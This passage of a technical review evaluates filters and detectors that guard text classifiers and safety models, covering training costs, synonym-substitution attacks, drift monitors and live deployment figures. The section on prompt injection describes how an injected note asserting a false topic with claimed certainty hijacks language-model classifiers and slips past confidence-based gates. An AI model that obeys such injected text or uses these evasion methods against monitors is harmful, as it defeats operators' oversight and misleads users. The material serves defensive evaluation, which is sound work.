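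### What an operator has to fit

Preparation ranges from choosing one number to training a whole neural network. Of the amounts of data below, only the 772 texts are a minimum requirement. The others are examples from the calculations and studies described here.

| What the operator fits | Data | Main work |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 1,000 good texts | Score each text once |
| Class means and covariance matrix | At least 772 good texts with class labels, for 768 numbers and four classes | Run the encoder once per text, invert one matrix |
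| Reference set for nearest neighbours | 100,000 good texts | Run the encoder once per text |
| SVM or LightGBM on word frequencies | 27,641 labelled prompts (Majhi and colleagues) | Count terms, fit weights or trees |
| Small network on fixed embeddings | 24,665 labelled sentences (Liu and colleagues) | Run the encoder, train the small network |
| Fine-tuned language model | 4,064 labelled queries (Ahmed and colleagues) | Run and adjust the whole model many times |

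The first three need no bad texts and very little computing. If an encoder takes 18.4 ms per text, like the small classifier in Ahmed and colleagues' system, it processes 10,000 texts one at a time in about three minutes. The covariance matrix takes up 2.4 megabytes. A reference set of 100,000 embeddings takes up about 307 megabytes, and searching it adds computation to every later request.

Keeping the encoder fixed also means a check takes less compute to train. Liu and colleagues trained only a small network with about 560,000 weights, going through their data 30 times in batches of 64. That comes to roughly 11,600 updates, which should take a GPU minutes at most. Much of the effort goes into creating the data. They had a language model write documents, user requests and attacks.

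Fine-tuning a whole model takes more compute, and the amount varies widely. Majhi and colleagues fine-tuned DeBERTa and Gemma with LoRA, a method that trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. They made three passes over 27,641 prompts, or about 83,000 training steps if each prompt is counted as one step. They trained Mamba in two phases, with three passes over about 500,000 texts on hate speech, toxicity and personal data, then five passes over about 510,000 jailbreak and altered texts. Counted the same way, this is about 4 million steps, nearly 50 times as many. A small model such as Mamba can therefore take a lot of compute to train even if it takes little to run.

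Majhi and colleagues exclude training from their study, and Ahmed and colleagues give the training settings but not how long training took. An operator therefore can't work out from either paper how many requests a check with a lower running cost must handle before the savings exceed its training cost.

The duration of the final run would also understate the cost, because some runs fail. Majhi and colleagues found that DeBERTa learned nothing useful at one common numerical precision. When the settings contained the wrong layer names, the software trained only the final layer and gave no warning. Training on a new task can also worsen performance on an old one. Mamba's F1 on toxic text fell from 0.628 to 0.301 after its second phase, so an operator who needs both abilities would have to repeat some of the earlier training or keep two models.

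A checker that leaves the classifier unchanged can still be slow to prepare. SelfChecker tries every combination of layers to find the best one for each class. A 16-layer network has 65,535 combinations per class, and a 20-layer network has 1,048,575. With 100 classes, the 20-layer network requires more than 100 million comparisons on the validation images, and each additional layer doubles that number.

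For trained safety checks, people's time may cost more than the computing. Ahmed and colleagues had an expert write 188 attacks and a second person verify each one. They also reviewed paraphrases by hand and kept 1,440. At half a minute per paraphrase, that review alone would take at least 12 hours. (With 612 attacks from public benchmarks, these total 2,240, but the paper's dataset summary lists 2,840.) Their design also includes retraining the message classifier every month on human-reviewed cases, so part of this work recurs for as long as the filter is in service. A distance check needs less upkeep, since the operator can add new good texts to the reference set and recalibrate the threshold without labelling any attacks.

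## Tests against attackers

Researchers usually choose benchmark texts before they run the filter, but an attacker can change a text, look at the response and try again. How much a test reveals therefore depends on what its attacker knows. Random corruption, such as typing errors, does not depend on the classifier or the filter. In a standard attack, the attacker uses the classifier's outputs to search for edits, often synonym swaps, that change the label. In a filter-aware attack, the attacker searches for edits that also pass the filter.

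Reports that call a detector "robust" don't always specify the kind of attack. Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) examine 16 image detectors in *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for Post-hoc OOD Detectors* and note that the word can refer to resistance to attacks on the underlying classifier or on the detector itself.

### Random corruption and standard attacks

GuardChain's test with typing errors and invisible characters is close to random corruption. Good results in such a test do not show that a system will withstand an attacker who searches for edits that work. Suppose 1% of the possible edits to an article change its label and pass the filter. If a test applies one random edit to each article, the system will withstand about 99% of the edits. But an attacker who tries 200 independent edits of one article has an 87% chance (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰) of finding one that works.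 An attacker who can also see the classifier's probabilities can use them to choose each new edit.

The edits differ too. A typing error leaves an odd spelling that a perplexity check can notice, while a synonym is an ordinary word.

*Toward Stronger Textual Attack Detectors* (Colombo, Picot and colleagues, 2023) introduces STAKEOUT, a benchmark built from nine standard attacks that swap words or edit characters. The attacks needed about 800 queries per text on average. They targeted only the classifier, a BERT or RoBERTa model trained on film reviews or news topics.

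The paper's own detector, LAROUSSE, repeatedly splits the embedding space in two at random. For each split, it measures the share of training texts from the predicted class that lie on the same side as the new text. A low average means the text is far from the centre of its class. With BERT, LAROUSSE had an AUROC of 0.920, and it flagged 32.1% of clean texts when it caught 90% of attacks. Mahalanobis distance flagged 49.7% on the same embeddings but only 32.3% when it used the logits, so much of the apparent advantage came from the choice of layer.

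These averages also hide large differences between attacks. On short film reviews, the false-alarm rate at 90% detection ranged from under 10% for one attack to over 70% for another. An operator who doesn't know which attack to expect can't rely on the average.

Colombo and colleagues suggest that LAROUSSE is safer than Mahalanobis distance because attackers cannot compute gradients through it. However, many attacks on text query a model and need no gradients. The paper's main experiments do not include an attack on LAROUSSE.

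### RTD-Guard and replaced words

Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RTD-Guard*, use a model that learned to spot replaced words during its pretraining. This model is the discriminator of ELECTRA, a pretrained language model. A second model, the generator, replaced some of the tokens in each training text with plausible alternatives, typically after masking about 15% of them. The discriminator then had to decide for every token whether it was original. Synonym attacks also replace words, so Zhu et al. use the discriminator without further training:

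1. The discriminator gives each token a probability of being a replacement.
2. The filter masks the five tokens with the highest probabilities, which means putting a neutral placeholder in their place.
3. The protected classifier processes both the original text *x* and the masked text *x*′.
4. The suspicion score is *u*(*x*) = (*p*_c(*x*) − *p*_c(*x*′))², where *c* is the classifier's label for the original text. The default threshold of 0.09 corresponds to a change of 0.3 in the probability.

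In one of the paper's examples, BERT correctly labels a news item about an email scam as Science and Technology with probability 0.97. An attack replaces three adjacent words, which changes the label to World with probability 0.54. With the suspicious tokens masked, BERT again gives the correct label, with probability 0.96. The probability of World therefore falls by at least 0.50, so the score is at least 0.25 and the filter raises an alarm.

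The method works only if clean texts keep their labels after losing five tokens. Zhu and colleagues argue that the most suspicious tokens in a clean text tend to be names and rare words, which seldom affect the label. GradMask, an earlier detector, masks the words that most influence the current prediction. In a clean text, these words often carry the meaning, so masking more of them causes more false alarms. Deleting the suspicious tokens or replacing them with likely words worked about as well as masking, which suggests that finding the right tokens matters more than how the filter removes them.

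The test used four word-substitution attacks (TextFooler, PWWS, BAE and TF-adj) on BERT classifiers for AG News, IMDB film reviews and Yelp restaurant reviews. The table gives detection rates on AG News at a false-alarm rate of 10%, twice the 5% used in most of the earlier comparisons. The last column gives the total running time per text, calculated from the paper's timings on 2,444 texts.

| Detector | TextFooler | PWWS | BAE | TF-adj | Time per text |
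|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity under GPT-2 | 69.5% | 66.2% | 23.0% | 31.4% | 50 ms |
| MLE: Gaussian fit to embeddings | 78.3% | 71.6% | 68.3% | 73.5% | 17 ms |
| FGWS: replace rare words with common synonyms | 82.4% | 91.0% | 65.0% | 64.1% | 32 ms |
| RDE: a more robust density estimate on embeddings | 95.8% | 89.7% | 89.6% | 92.2% | 26 ms |
| GradMask: mask influential words | 95.4% | 90.9% | 90.6% | 99.0% | 69 ms |
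| WDR: delete each word in turn | 96.5% | 94.2% | 91.4% | 94.1% | 157 ms |
| RTD-Guard | 97.5% | 98.1% | 98.1% | 100% | 14 ms |

Across the three datasets, RTD-Guard had the highest or joint-highest detection rate in 11 of 12 combinations of dataset and attack. In the other, TF-adj on IMDB, it caught 96.3% of attacks and RDE caught 98.7%. RTD-Guard's lead over WDR was often small, but WDR queries the classifier once for every word. The 10% false-alarm rate is high for live traffic. If 1% of texts were attacks, only about 9% of the alarms would be correct.

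For each text, RTD-Guard runs the discriminator once and queries the classifier twice, including the query the classifier has to answer anyway. This takes 14.4 ms in total, four times the classifier's own 3.6 ms, although the paper calls the total only marginally longer. Replacing the discriminator, which has 335 million parameters, with a version that has 14 million reduces the total to 11.8 ms but lowers detection of BAE on AG News from 98.1% to 90.9%. Texts in another language would need a discriminator trained on that language.

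None of the attacks targeted RTD-Guard. In the paper's threat model, the attacker queries only the classifier. The attacked texts come from a benchmark published with RDE in 2022, four years before RTD-Guard.

Standard attacks produce texts that are easy for this kind of filter to catch. They search only until the label changes, so the result tends to lie just beyond the boundary between two labels. In the paper's three worked examples, the wrong labels had probabilities of only 0.54, 0.63 and 0.72, and removing a few words reversed them. An attacker who knew about the filter would have a reason to keep searching for a text that the filter also accepts, and could run the discriminator too, since it is public.

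Zhu and colleagues show that RTD-Guard is a strong and fairly quick check against attackers who use existing tools and don't know about the filter. They also call it "future-proof", but their results don't support that, and the proof that robust detection is nearly as hard as robust classification is a reason to doubt it.

### A confidence check against prompt injection

*Ranked but Not Stopped* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests a low-confidence check against attackers who know what it measures. The protected classifiers are mostly language models that receive a news article and return a probability for each of four topics. The attacker adds text to the article that asserts a wrong topic. The attack counts as a hijack if the classifier switches to that topic.

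The five systems were gpt-6-luna, a commercial model from OpenAI for decisions of this kind; Kimi-K3 and Qwen3.8-Flash, two general language models; open-bosun, a small open decision model; and a DeBERTa classifier trained to judge whether one text implies another. The first three ran on a provider's servers. The five systems classified 78% to 90% of clean articles correctly.

The first experiment used 200 AG News articles, each with one randomly chosen wrong topic as the attacker's target. Five kinds of injected text in three positions gave 15 attacked versions of each article, and between 15% and 54% of the attempts succeeded, depending on the system. On four systems, low confidence distinguished hijacked answers from clean answers to the same articles with an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.90. On open-bosun, the AUROC was 0.55, which is not clearly better than chance.

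Yao and colleagues then used the score to build a filter, which they call a gate. They set its threshold with the split conformal rule on 100 separate clean articles, targeting a 5% false-alarm rate, and tested it on 200 new articles. The first attack was a plain note stating a false topic. The second added a sentence claiming that this topic was certain. They wrote that sentence without querying any of the models, so the attacker needed to know only that the filter uses confidence.

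| System | Label changed, plain note | Hijacks missed, plain note | Label changed, certainty claim | Hijacks missed, certainty claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-6-luna | 60% | 67% | 99% | 99% |
| Kimi-K3 | 27% | 51% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 21% | 70% | 100% | 100% |

The gate flagged 4% of clean articles on each of these systems, so its false-alarm rate was as intended. The claim of certainty helped the attacker by changing more labels and making the wrong answers more confident. On Kimi-K3, it raised the share of all attempts that changed the label and passed the gate from 14% to 100%. On the other two systems, the gate missed 87% to 97% of hijacks even with the plain note.

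Hijacked answers still tended to have lower confidence than clean answers in this experiment. On the three systems in the table, detecting hijacks by low confidence gave an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.91 for the plain note and 0.70 to 0.79 for the claim of certainty.

### How a score can rank hijacks well and stop none

Suppose a classifier gives 90 of 100 clean articles a top probability of 0.99 and the other ten top probabilities between 0.50 and 0.68. Every hijacked answer has a top probability of 0.80. If a lower top probability counts as more suspicious, each hijacked answer is more suspicious than 90 of the 100 clean answers, so the AUROC is 0.90.

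An operator who accepts at most five false alarms has to set the threshold at 0.60, which flags the five clean answers that score from 0.50 to 0.58. The hijacks score 0.80, well above the threshold, so they all pass. If the attacker raises their scores to 0.98, the AUROC remains 0.90. The AUROC compares the hijacks with all clean answers, most of which are almost certain, while the threshold depends only on the few least certain ones.

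The real thresholds were top probabilities between 0.62 and 0.70. With the claim of certainty, the median hijack had a top probability between 0.96 and 0.99.

Allowing 10% false alarms would stop every hijack in the invented example, but it did not on the real systems. Yao and colleagues also ran an automatic search for text that makes each system confident in the wrong topic. With a 10% false-alarm target, at least 99% of attempts using this text changed the label and passed the gate on the three systems in the table. On open-bosun, hijacked answers had higher confidence scores than clean ones (AUROC 0.16 to 0.20), so a confidence check would flag the clean answers first.

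The missed shares for the plain note are much less certain than those for the claim of certainty. The threshold depends on a handful of uncertain articles among the 100, and the 95% intervals for the three systems together span 21% to 100%. The researchers also chose this measure after fixing their analysis plans. Four experiments with different articles, thresholds or positions of the note gave missed shares between 42% and 76% for the plain note, while the lowest share for the claim of certainty in any experiment was 92%.

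Azizi and colleagues found a similar weakness in guardrail models. Yao and colleagues report that when Azizi's group set a confidence threshold that sent 5% of clean traffic for review, the average rate at which attacks got through fell only from 60.1% to 56.7%.

The ranking also depends on the task. On encyclopedia entries about companies, athletes, animals and films, low confidence had an AUROC between 0.81 and 1.00. On four easily confused categories of questions from Yahoo Answers, its AUROC was between 0.44 and 0.75, and it was clearly better than chance on only two systems. The systems classified only 71% to 78% of the clean questions correctly, so they were probably uncertain about many of those too.

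None of the prompts included a warning to disregard instructions in the article, and Yao and colleagues did not test detectors that examine the raw text. Either measure might have stopped some of these attacks, so the results apply to confidence used as the only defence.

### Adding a second phrasing of the question

Several obvious signals to add to low confidence come from the same model's answers. Yao and colleagues asked the model a yes-or-no question about the chosen topic and measured how far its probability of "yes" differed from the topic's probability. On AG News, this difference never ranked hijacks better than low confidence did. A learned combination of the two scores showed no detectable gain on any system.

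They also built a combined gate that prompts the classifier for the topic a second time, with different wording and the options in a different order. It flags an article if the two answers differ or if the first answer's confidence is too low. Like the single check, it is allowed to flag at most 5 of the 100 clean calibration articles.

| System | Clean articles on which the two answers differ | Attempts that pass, confidence only | Attempts that pass, combined gate |
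|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-6-luna | 7% | 98% | no threshold meets the limit |
| Kimi-K3 | 2% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 4% | 99% | 99% |

The attack in this table is the note with the claim of certainty. On gpt-6-luna, the disagreement check alone exceeds the 5% limit on false alarms, so no confidence threshold can bring the combined gate within the limit. On Qwen3.8-Flash, the disagreement check raises four of the five permitted false alarms. The confidence check can then flag only one more clean article, so its threshold must be lower than if it were used alone.

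The second question did not expose hijacks, so it did not justify that drawback. On all three systems, the second phrasing returned the attacker's topic for every hijack. A different model did little better, choosing the same wrong topic for 99% to 100% of them. The researchers had planned a larger test if the combined gate let through no more than half of the attempts on each system, but they did not run it because the results were far from that threshold.

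The two checks fail together because both use the article with the attacker's note still in it. Comparing two answers helps if an attack affects them differently, as might happen when a synonym exploits a quirk of one model. But the injected note contains an instruction to choose a particular topic, which any model reading the article will see, and it works equally well when the question changes. The note also raises the probability of that topic, so it defeats the confidence check and still has its full effect on the second answer.

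A second check would be more useful if the text that defeats the first made the second more likely to flag the input. For example, a claim about the correct label is unusual in a news article, so a classifier trained to find injected instructions might flag the sentence that creates the false confidence. The attacker would still control the text this classifier reads, and could try to rewrite the sentence to pass both checks. Testing whether such a rewrite exists would require an experiment with the complete filter.

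### What a fair test requires

A fair test of a filter meant to stop attackers lets the attacker know the filter's design. An attack succeeds if the classifier mislabels the text and the filter accepts it, so the test should let the attacker pursue both goals at once. When researchers add a check, they need to search for attacks again, because those that defeated the old filter may not be the best ones against the new one.

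A test report should state whether the attacker can see labels, probabilities or the filter's decisions, and how many queries the search used. A short search that fails is weak evidence that the filter is robust. The automatic search by Yao and colleagues chose from only 840 combinations of handwritten parts, and they acknowledge that stronger methods might be more effective.

Evaluators should set the threshold on separate clean texts and keep it fixed during the attack. The main result is then the share of attempts that succeed at the operator's intended false-alarm rate, with AUROC as a secondary measure. Results for each attack are more useful than an average because an attacker can choose whichever attack works best.

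The clean texts in a test should include harmless ones that resemble attacks, such as an article with a real editor's note. The test should also measure false alarms that attackers cause deliberately. In *RedHerring Attack*, Rusert (2025) altered texts to trigger three detectors while the classifier still labeled the texts correctly. Average detection accuracy fell by 20 to 71 percentage points, depending on the detector and dataset.

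Not every filter has to pass all of these tests. Lorenz and colleagues want every evaluation of an OOD detector to include standard attacks, but they do not regard defence against attackers who adapt to the detector as the ultimate goal. That is reasonable for a filter that only keeps recipes and poems away from a news classifier. If the publisher also relies on the filter to stop contributors from deliberately getting their articles into the wrong section, it needs to be tested against people who know it is there.

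## Evidence from changing traffic and live systems

A filter's traffic can change even if nobody attacks it. A test set contains texts from one period, and Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues argue that held-out data rarely represent the variety of inputs in deployment. Developers therefore often discover failures only after a system is in service. They recommend logging the monitor's decisions and recalibrating the monitor at set intervals. However, Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues ran no experiments, and their worked example is a medical system.

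Researchers can study changing traffic with simulated streams, which mix recorded texts in proportions that change over time. The correct labels and the start of each change are therefore known. Live traffic comes from real users, but nobody knows the correct labels for most of it. The two methods described below for adapting a filter have been tested only on simulated streams. The figures for live traffic come from Anthropic, which develops the chat model Claude.

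### How a threshold ages

A calibrated threshold limits false alarms only while new good texts are exchangeable with the calibration texts. Suppose the suspicion scores of good articles are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the threshold gives a false-alarm rate of 5%. If an election raises the mean to 0.5, the rate rises to about 13%.

The publisher can see how many texts the filter flags, but not why the number changes. In the earlier example, with 1% bad texts, a detection rate of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, the filter flags 5.9% of traffic. If this rises to 8%, the false-alarm rate may have risen to 7.1%, or the share of bad texts may have risen to 3.3%. An editor who checks 100 flagged texts would find about 12 bad ones if the false-alarm rate had risen, and about 40 if the share of bad texts had risen.

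Missed texts are harder to find. The filter in this example accepts 941,000 texts, of which 500 are bad, so a random sample of 1,000 accepted texts contains 0.5 bad ones on average. Even if the detection rate fell to 50%, the average would be only about 5.

### Estimating when a verdict is wrong

Sandoval and Topcu (2026), in *Regime-Conditional Verification*, estimate errors from the classifier's internal state. Their protected classifier is itself a safety classifier, which labels each pair of a user's prompt and a language model's answer "safe" or "unsafe". A "safe" verdict can be wrong only because the classifier missed something, and an "unsafe" verdict only because it flagged something harmless. Regime-conditional verification (RCV) therefore trains a separate probe, a small logistic regression, for each verdict *v*:

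*q*ᵥ(*x*) = σ(*a*ᵥ(*w*ᵥ · *h*(*x*)) + *b*ᵥ).

Here *q*ᵥ(*x*) is the estimated probability that the verdict is correct, and *h*(*x*) is a vector from the classifier's last layer. Training determines the weights *w*ᵥ, and a separate calibration set determines *a*ᵥ and *b*ᵥ. If *q*ᵥ(*x*) is below 0.5, RCV reverses the verdict.

A single probe would have to weight the features the same way for missed threats and false alarms. Separate probes gave more correct verdicts in all 60 paired comparisons. Once the probes had separate weights, calibrating them separately made almost no difference.

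"Correct" here means agreeing with GPT-5-Nano, an OpenAI language model that applied a written policy to every item. Sandoval and Topcu also compared the results with human labels that RCV had not used. In the table, the value before each arrow is for the classifier alone, and the value after it is for the classifier with RCV. The last two columns use GPT-5-Nano's labels.

| Classifier and dataset | Agreement with GPT-5-Nano | Agreement with human labels | Missed unsafe items that RCV caught | False-alarm rate |
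|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-Guard-3, PKU-SafeRLHF | 86.4% → 92.6% | 89.2% → 92.2% | 70.3% | 4.9% → 8.0% |
| WildGuard, PKU-SafeRLHF | 90.6% → 93.2% | 91.7% → 92.3% | 38.3% | 12.0% → 6.7% |
| Beaver, PKU-SafeRLHF | 78.7% → 92.0% | 81.3% → 91.6% | 80.6% | 1.8% → 8.8% |
| Llama-Guard-3, WildGuardMix | 92.3% → 94.3% | 95.0% → 94.6% | 34.6% | 4.1% → 2.6% |
| WildGuard, WildGuardMix | 93.2% → 94.5% | 98.7% → 95.7% | 29.1% | 3.8% → 2.6% |
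| Beaver, WildGuardMix | 89.8% → 93.3% | 90.3% → 93.8% | 54.6% | 0.5% → 2.8% |

Agreement with GPT-5-Nano rose in all six cases, but agreement with the human labels fell in two. GPT-5-Nano matched the human labels on only 92% to 93% of items, and RCV learns those disagreements along with the rest of the policy.

The gains also depend on how much of the traffic is unsafe. On PKU-SafeRLHF, RCV raised Beaver's false-alarm rate by 7 percentage points. If 1% of traffic were unsafe, the extra false alarms would affect 6.9% of all items, while RCV could correct at most 1% by catching every unsafe item. An operator would need to recalibrate the probes on a realistic mix of traffic before letting them reverse verdicts.

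RCV requires access to the classifier's internal state, which a commercial service may not provide. With only the confidence score, RCV caught 22.4% of the unsafe items that Llama-Guard-3 missed on PKU-SafeRLHF, down from 70.3%. Llama-Guard-3 had labeled many of the missed items "safe" with high confidence.

### A drift alarm without labels

If the probes are calibrated to current traffic, the average of 1 − *q*ᵥ(*x*) over all "safe" verdicts equals the share of those verdicts that are wrong. New kinds of input can make the probes miscalibrated, so a change in this average is more reliable as a sign that something has changed than as a measure of the exact error rate.

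For each verdict, RCV counts how often *q*ᵥ(*x*) falls below 0.5 and how often it falls below 0.95. Each of the four counters has a running total *S*, which starts at 0 and changes with every item:

*S* ← max(0, *S* + ln(*r*₁/*r*₀)) if the item counts, and

*S* ← max(0, *S* + ln((1 − *r*₁)/(1 − *r*₀))) if it does not,

where *r*₀ is the normal rate of counted items and *r*₁ is a higher rate that the operator wants to detect. If *r*₀ is 5% and *r*₁ is 10%, a counted item adds 0.69 and any other item subtracts 0.05. At the normal rate, the total keeps falling back towards 0, but at 10% it grows by about 0.02 per item. An alarm sounds when any total passes its threshold.

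Sandoval and Topcu tested the alarm on simulated traffic for Llama-Guard-3. After 2,000 ordinary items, a campaign introduced a category of harm that was absent from the probes' training data, such as fraud or disinformation. The attack rate, meaning the probability that the next item belonged to the campaign, rose steadily from 0 to 30% over 19,000 items. The alarm went off for all ten campaigns in all ten runs, at a median attack rate of 11.5%.

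By the time of the alarm, about 7,300 items had arrived since the campaign began, and about 420 of them were part of it. Not all of these were unsafe. Sandoval and Topcu report that between 10.5% and 40.9% got through, depending on the category. If these are shares of all campaign items, roughly 45 to 170 unsafe items had got through before the alarm.

The experiment does not show whether the alarm would detect a campaign that stayed at an attack rate of 1%. On a service with a million items a day, such a campaign would send 10,000 of them.

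The monitor also raised false alarms on 14 of 90 streams without a campaign. At that rate, a service handling a million items a day would have about eight false alarms daily. The estimate is rough because all 90 streams were versions of the same recorded traffic.

A simpler monitor, score-KS, compares the distribution of scores in successive windows of traffic. It also detected all 100 runs, at a median attack rate of 13.4%, and raised no false alarms on the 90 clean streams. About 570 campaign items would have arrived before it detected the campaign, compared with 420 for RCV's monitor. RCV's monitor raised more false alarms, though, so it might not be faster if both had the same false-alarm rate.

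A third monitor, ATC, which counts low-confidence answers, raised an alarm on every clean stream because its threshold did not allow for a small rise in the share of such answers, from 6.1% in the calibration data to 7.3% in later clean traffic.

### Repairing the probes after an alarm

After an alarm, the operator obtains labels for 300 recent items, refits the probes on them, and tests the new probes on another 300 labelled items. The new probes pass if their detection rate is at most 5 percentage points lower than before the campaign and their false-alarm rate is at most 5 points higher. If they fail, the operator can add 300 more training labels up to three times before fine-tuning the classifier itself.

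In 79 of 100 simulated episodes, new probes passed without any change to the classifier, 64 of them on the first attempt. The median number of labels used across all episodes was 600. With as many labels as the dataset could supply, up to 3,720, the number of successful repairs rose to 87.

These successes overstate how much the repairs achieved. On the same test items, the new probes had a higher detection rate than the old ones in 44 of the 79 repaired episodes, the same rate in 27 and a lower rate in 8. The median improvement was 1.4 percentage points. The old probes probably already met the standard in many episodes, since their median detection rate was 79.2% in the episodes that passed. In the one episode for which the paper gives the exact requirement, a rate of 76.1% was enough.

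The test is also coarse. In the same episode, one set of 300 test items contained only 47 unsafe ones, so each unsafe item changed the detection rate by 2.1 points. RCV with the original classifier failed on this set but passed on a larger set of 2,820 items. Sandoval and Topcu carried out the fine-tuning only in this episode, and they acknowledge that the episode does not prove fine-tuning was necessary.

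The monitor can also miss attacks when campaigns are repeated, because after each successful repair it treats the latest campaign as part of normal traffic. Of five sequences of campaigns, two ended with a campaign that raised no alarm, one involving fraud and the other material harm. By then, earlier attacks made up 54% and 43% of the traffic it treated as normal. Both categories had raised an alarm in all ten runs when they were the only campaign. Without an alarm, RCV requests no new labels, so an operator who relies on it alone would not notice the failure.

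### Learning from unfamiliar prompts

AdaptiveGuard, the GPT-2 filter by Yang and colleagues, updates the classifier itself. It flags a prompt as unfamiliar if the prompt's Mahalanobis distance exceeds that of 99% of the training prompts. Each flagged prompt triggers a small LoRA update. The idea came from work on a toll-road company's customer-service assistant, but the tests used simulated waves of attacks.

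The distance check caught 95.5% of 1,050 jailbreak prompts, with a precision of 96.8%. These figures imply about 33 false alarms among the 954 familiar prompts, or 3.5% instead of the intended 1%, probably because the threshold was set using training prompts.

If 1% of live traffic were jailbreaks, only about 22% of flagged prompts would be jailbreaks. An update that treated every flagged prompt as an attack would therefore mostly train the filter to block harmless prompts. Yang and colleagues' experiment avoided this problem because it used only jailbreaks that the distance check had caught.

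For each of ten kinds of jailbreak, researchers kept 50 prompts for testing and used the rest to update AdaptiveGuard, one prompt at a time. AdaptiveGuard needed a median of 2 updates to reach its best detection rate, and LlamaGuard needed 4 under the same procedure. Encoded prompts and prompts in Zulu took longer to learn than attacks that follow a fixed template.

After the updates, AdaptiveGuard had a median F1 of 85% on the familiar prompts, compared with 80% for the larger LlamaGuard. Its F1 changed by at most 0.4 points during the updates. However, 640 of the 954 familiar prompts were unsafe, so a filter that flagged every prompt would also have an F1 of 80% if "unsafe" is the positive class. With all its weights updated instead of using LoRA, AdaptiveGuard had an F1 of 80% and caught every test jailbreak, as would a filter that flagged every prompt.

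The test contained no harmless prompts in unfamiliar formats, such as a recipe in Base64, so it cannot show whether AdaptiveGuard learned to recognise attacks or only their unusual form. Yang and colleagues also updated one model on all ten kinds of attack in turn, but tested it only on the kind it had just learned, which does not support their conclusion that it still recognises earlier attacks.

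### Refusals and computation on live traffic

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's filters for Claude, which use one classifier to screen the prompt and another to screen the answer as Claude generates it. The version designed to block information about chemical weapons increased refusals on live Claude.ai traffic by 0.38 percentage points and computation by 23.7%. In an automated test, Claude refused more than 95% of new jailbreak attempts with these filters, compared with 14% without them.

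Invited attackers spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more on an earlier prototype without finding a jailbreak that worked on most of the target questions. That prototype refused far more requests than the later version, so its resistance to attack and the later version's low refusal rate are results from two different systems.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the successor system. Attackers had evaded the older input filter by scattering a harmful request across a piece of code and asking the model to reassemble it. The new system therefore evaluates each answer together with its prompt.

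To reduce computation, Cunningham and colleagues first built a cascade whose first classifier used about a third as much compute as the second. All traffic went through the first classifier, and about 10% continued to the second. The cascade therefore used about 1/3 + 0.1 = 0.43 times the compute needed to run the second classifier on everything, and the first classifier accounted for 77% of that.

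The final system replaces the first classifier with a linear probe on Claude's internal state, which adds almost no computation. The system needs over 40 times less computation than a single classifier that reads every prompt and answer. That single classifier needed about 50% more computation than the older pair of filters, so the saving relative to the pair is closer to a factor of 27.

In a shadow deployment, which scored real exchanges without blocking them, the new system flagged 0.05% of live traffic, or 500 flags per million exchanges. The 2025 system produced 3,800 extra refusals per million, but the two figures come from different periods and may cover different policies.

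The flag rate limits how high the false-alarm rate can be. Even if all 500 flags per million exchanges were wrong and 1% of traffic were harmful, the false-alarm rate would be only 0.051%. But the flag rate doesn't measure how many attacks the system missed, and precision could still be low. If 100 in a million exchanges were attacks, at most 20% of the flags would be correct.

Neither paper's headline results include the work of reviewing flags. If a person spent one minute checking each flag, 500 flags would take about 8 hours and 3,800 would take about 63 hours.

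### Maintenance and ordinary text classifiers

*A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025) records the views of more than 45 researchers and practitioners who met in San Francisco in November 2024 for the Columbia Convening, which Mozilla and Columbia University organised. The paper contains expert judgement but no new measurements.

The participants thought most content filters had a fixed policy and limited ability to adapt to a new use. A filter adds delay and uses memory, which can be a problem on cheap phones, and it is another component that can fail. When traffic drifts, both the filter and the model behind it may need retraining. The report also found few tools for monitoring content safety in production.

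False alarms can affect some groups more than others. François and colleagues cite early versions of Perspective API, which rated comments as more toxic if they contained words such as "Muslim" or "gay". An operator therefore needs to measure the false-alarm rate separately for different topics and languages.

They also suggest using a small filter on live traffic and a larger, slower one on stored texts. The publisher could use the larger filter to search accepted articles for likely misses. This would find more misses per hour of an editor's time than random sampling, but it would not find texts that both filters miss.

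None of these sources reports refusals, added computation or review load for a filter in front of an ordinary text classifier in production. Anthropic's figures are a poor substitute because its filters screen for a narrow range of dangerous content unrelated to most conversations, whereas a news filter has to separate gardening columns from business reports. Judging the answer together with the prompt also helps much less when the answer is a single topic label.

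The publisher could run a shadow deployment to measure the flag rate, precision, delay and review time on its own traffic. For a few weeks, the filter would score live articles without rejecting any, while editors labelled random samples of flagged and unflagged texts. The detection rate would remain uncertain unless the unflagged sample was large.
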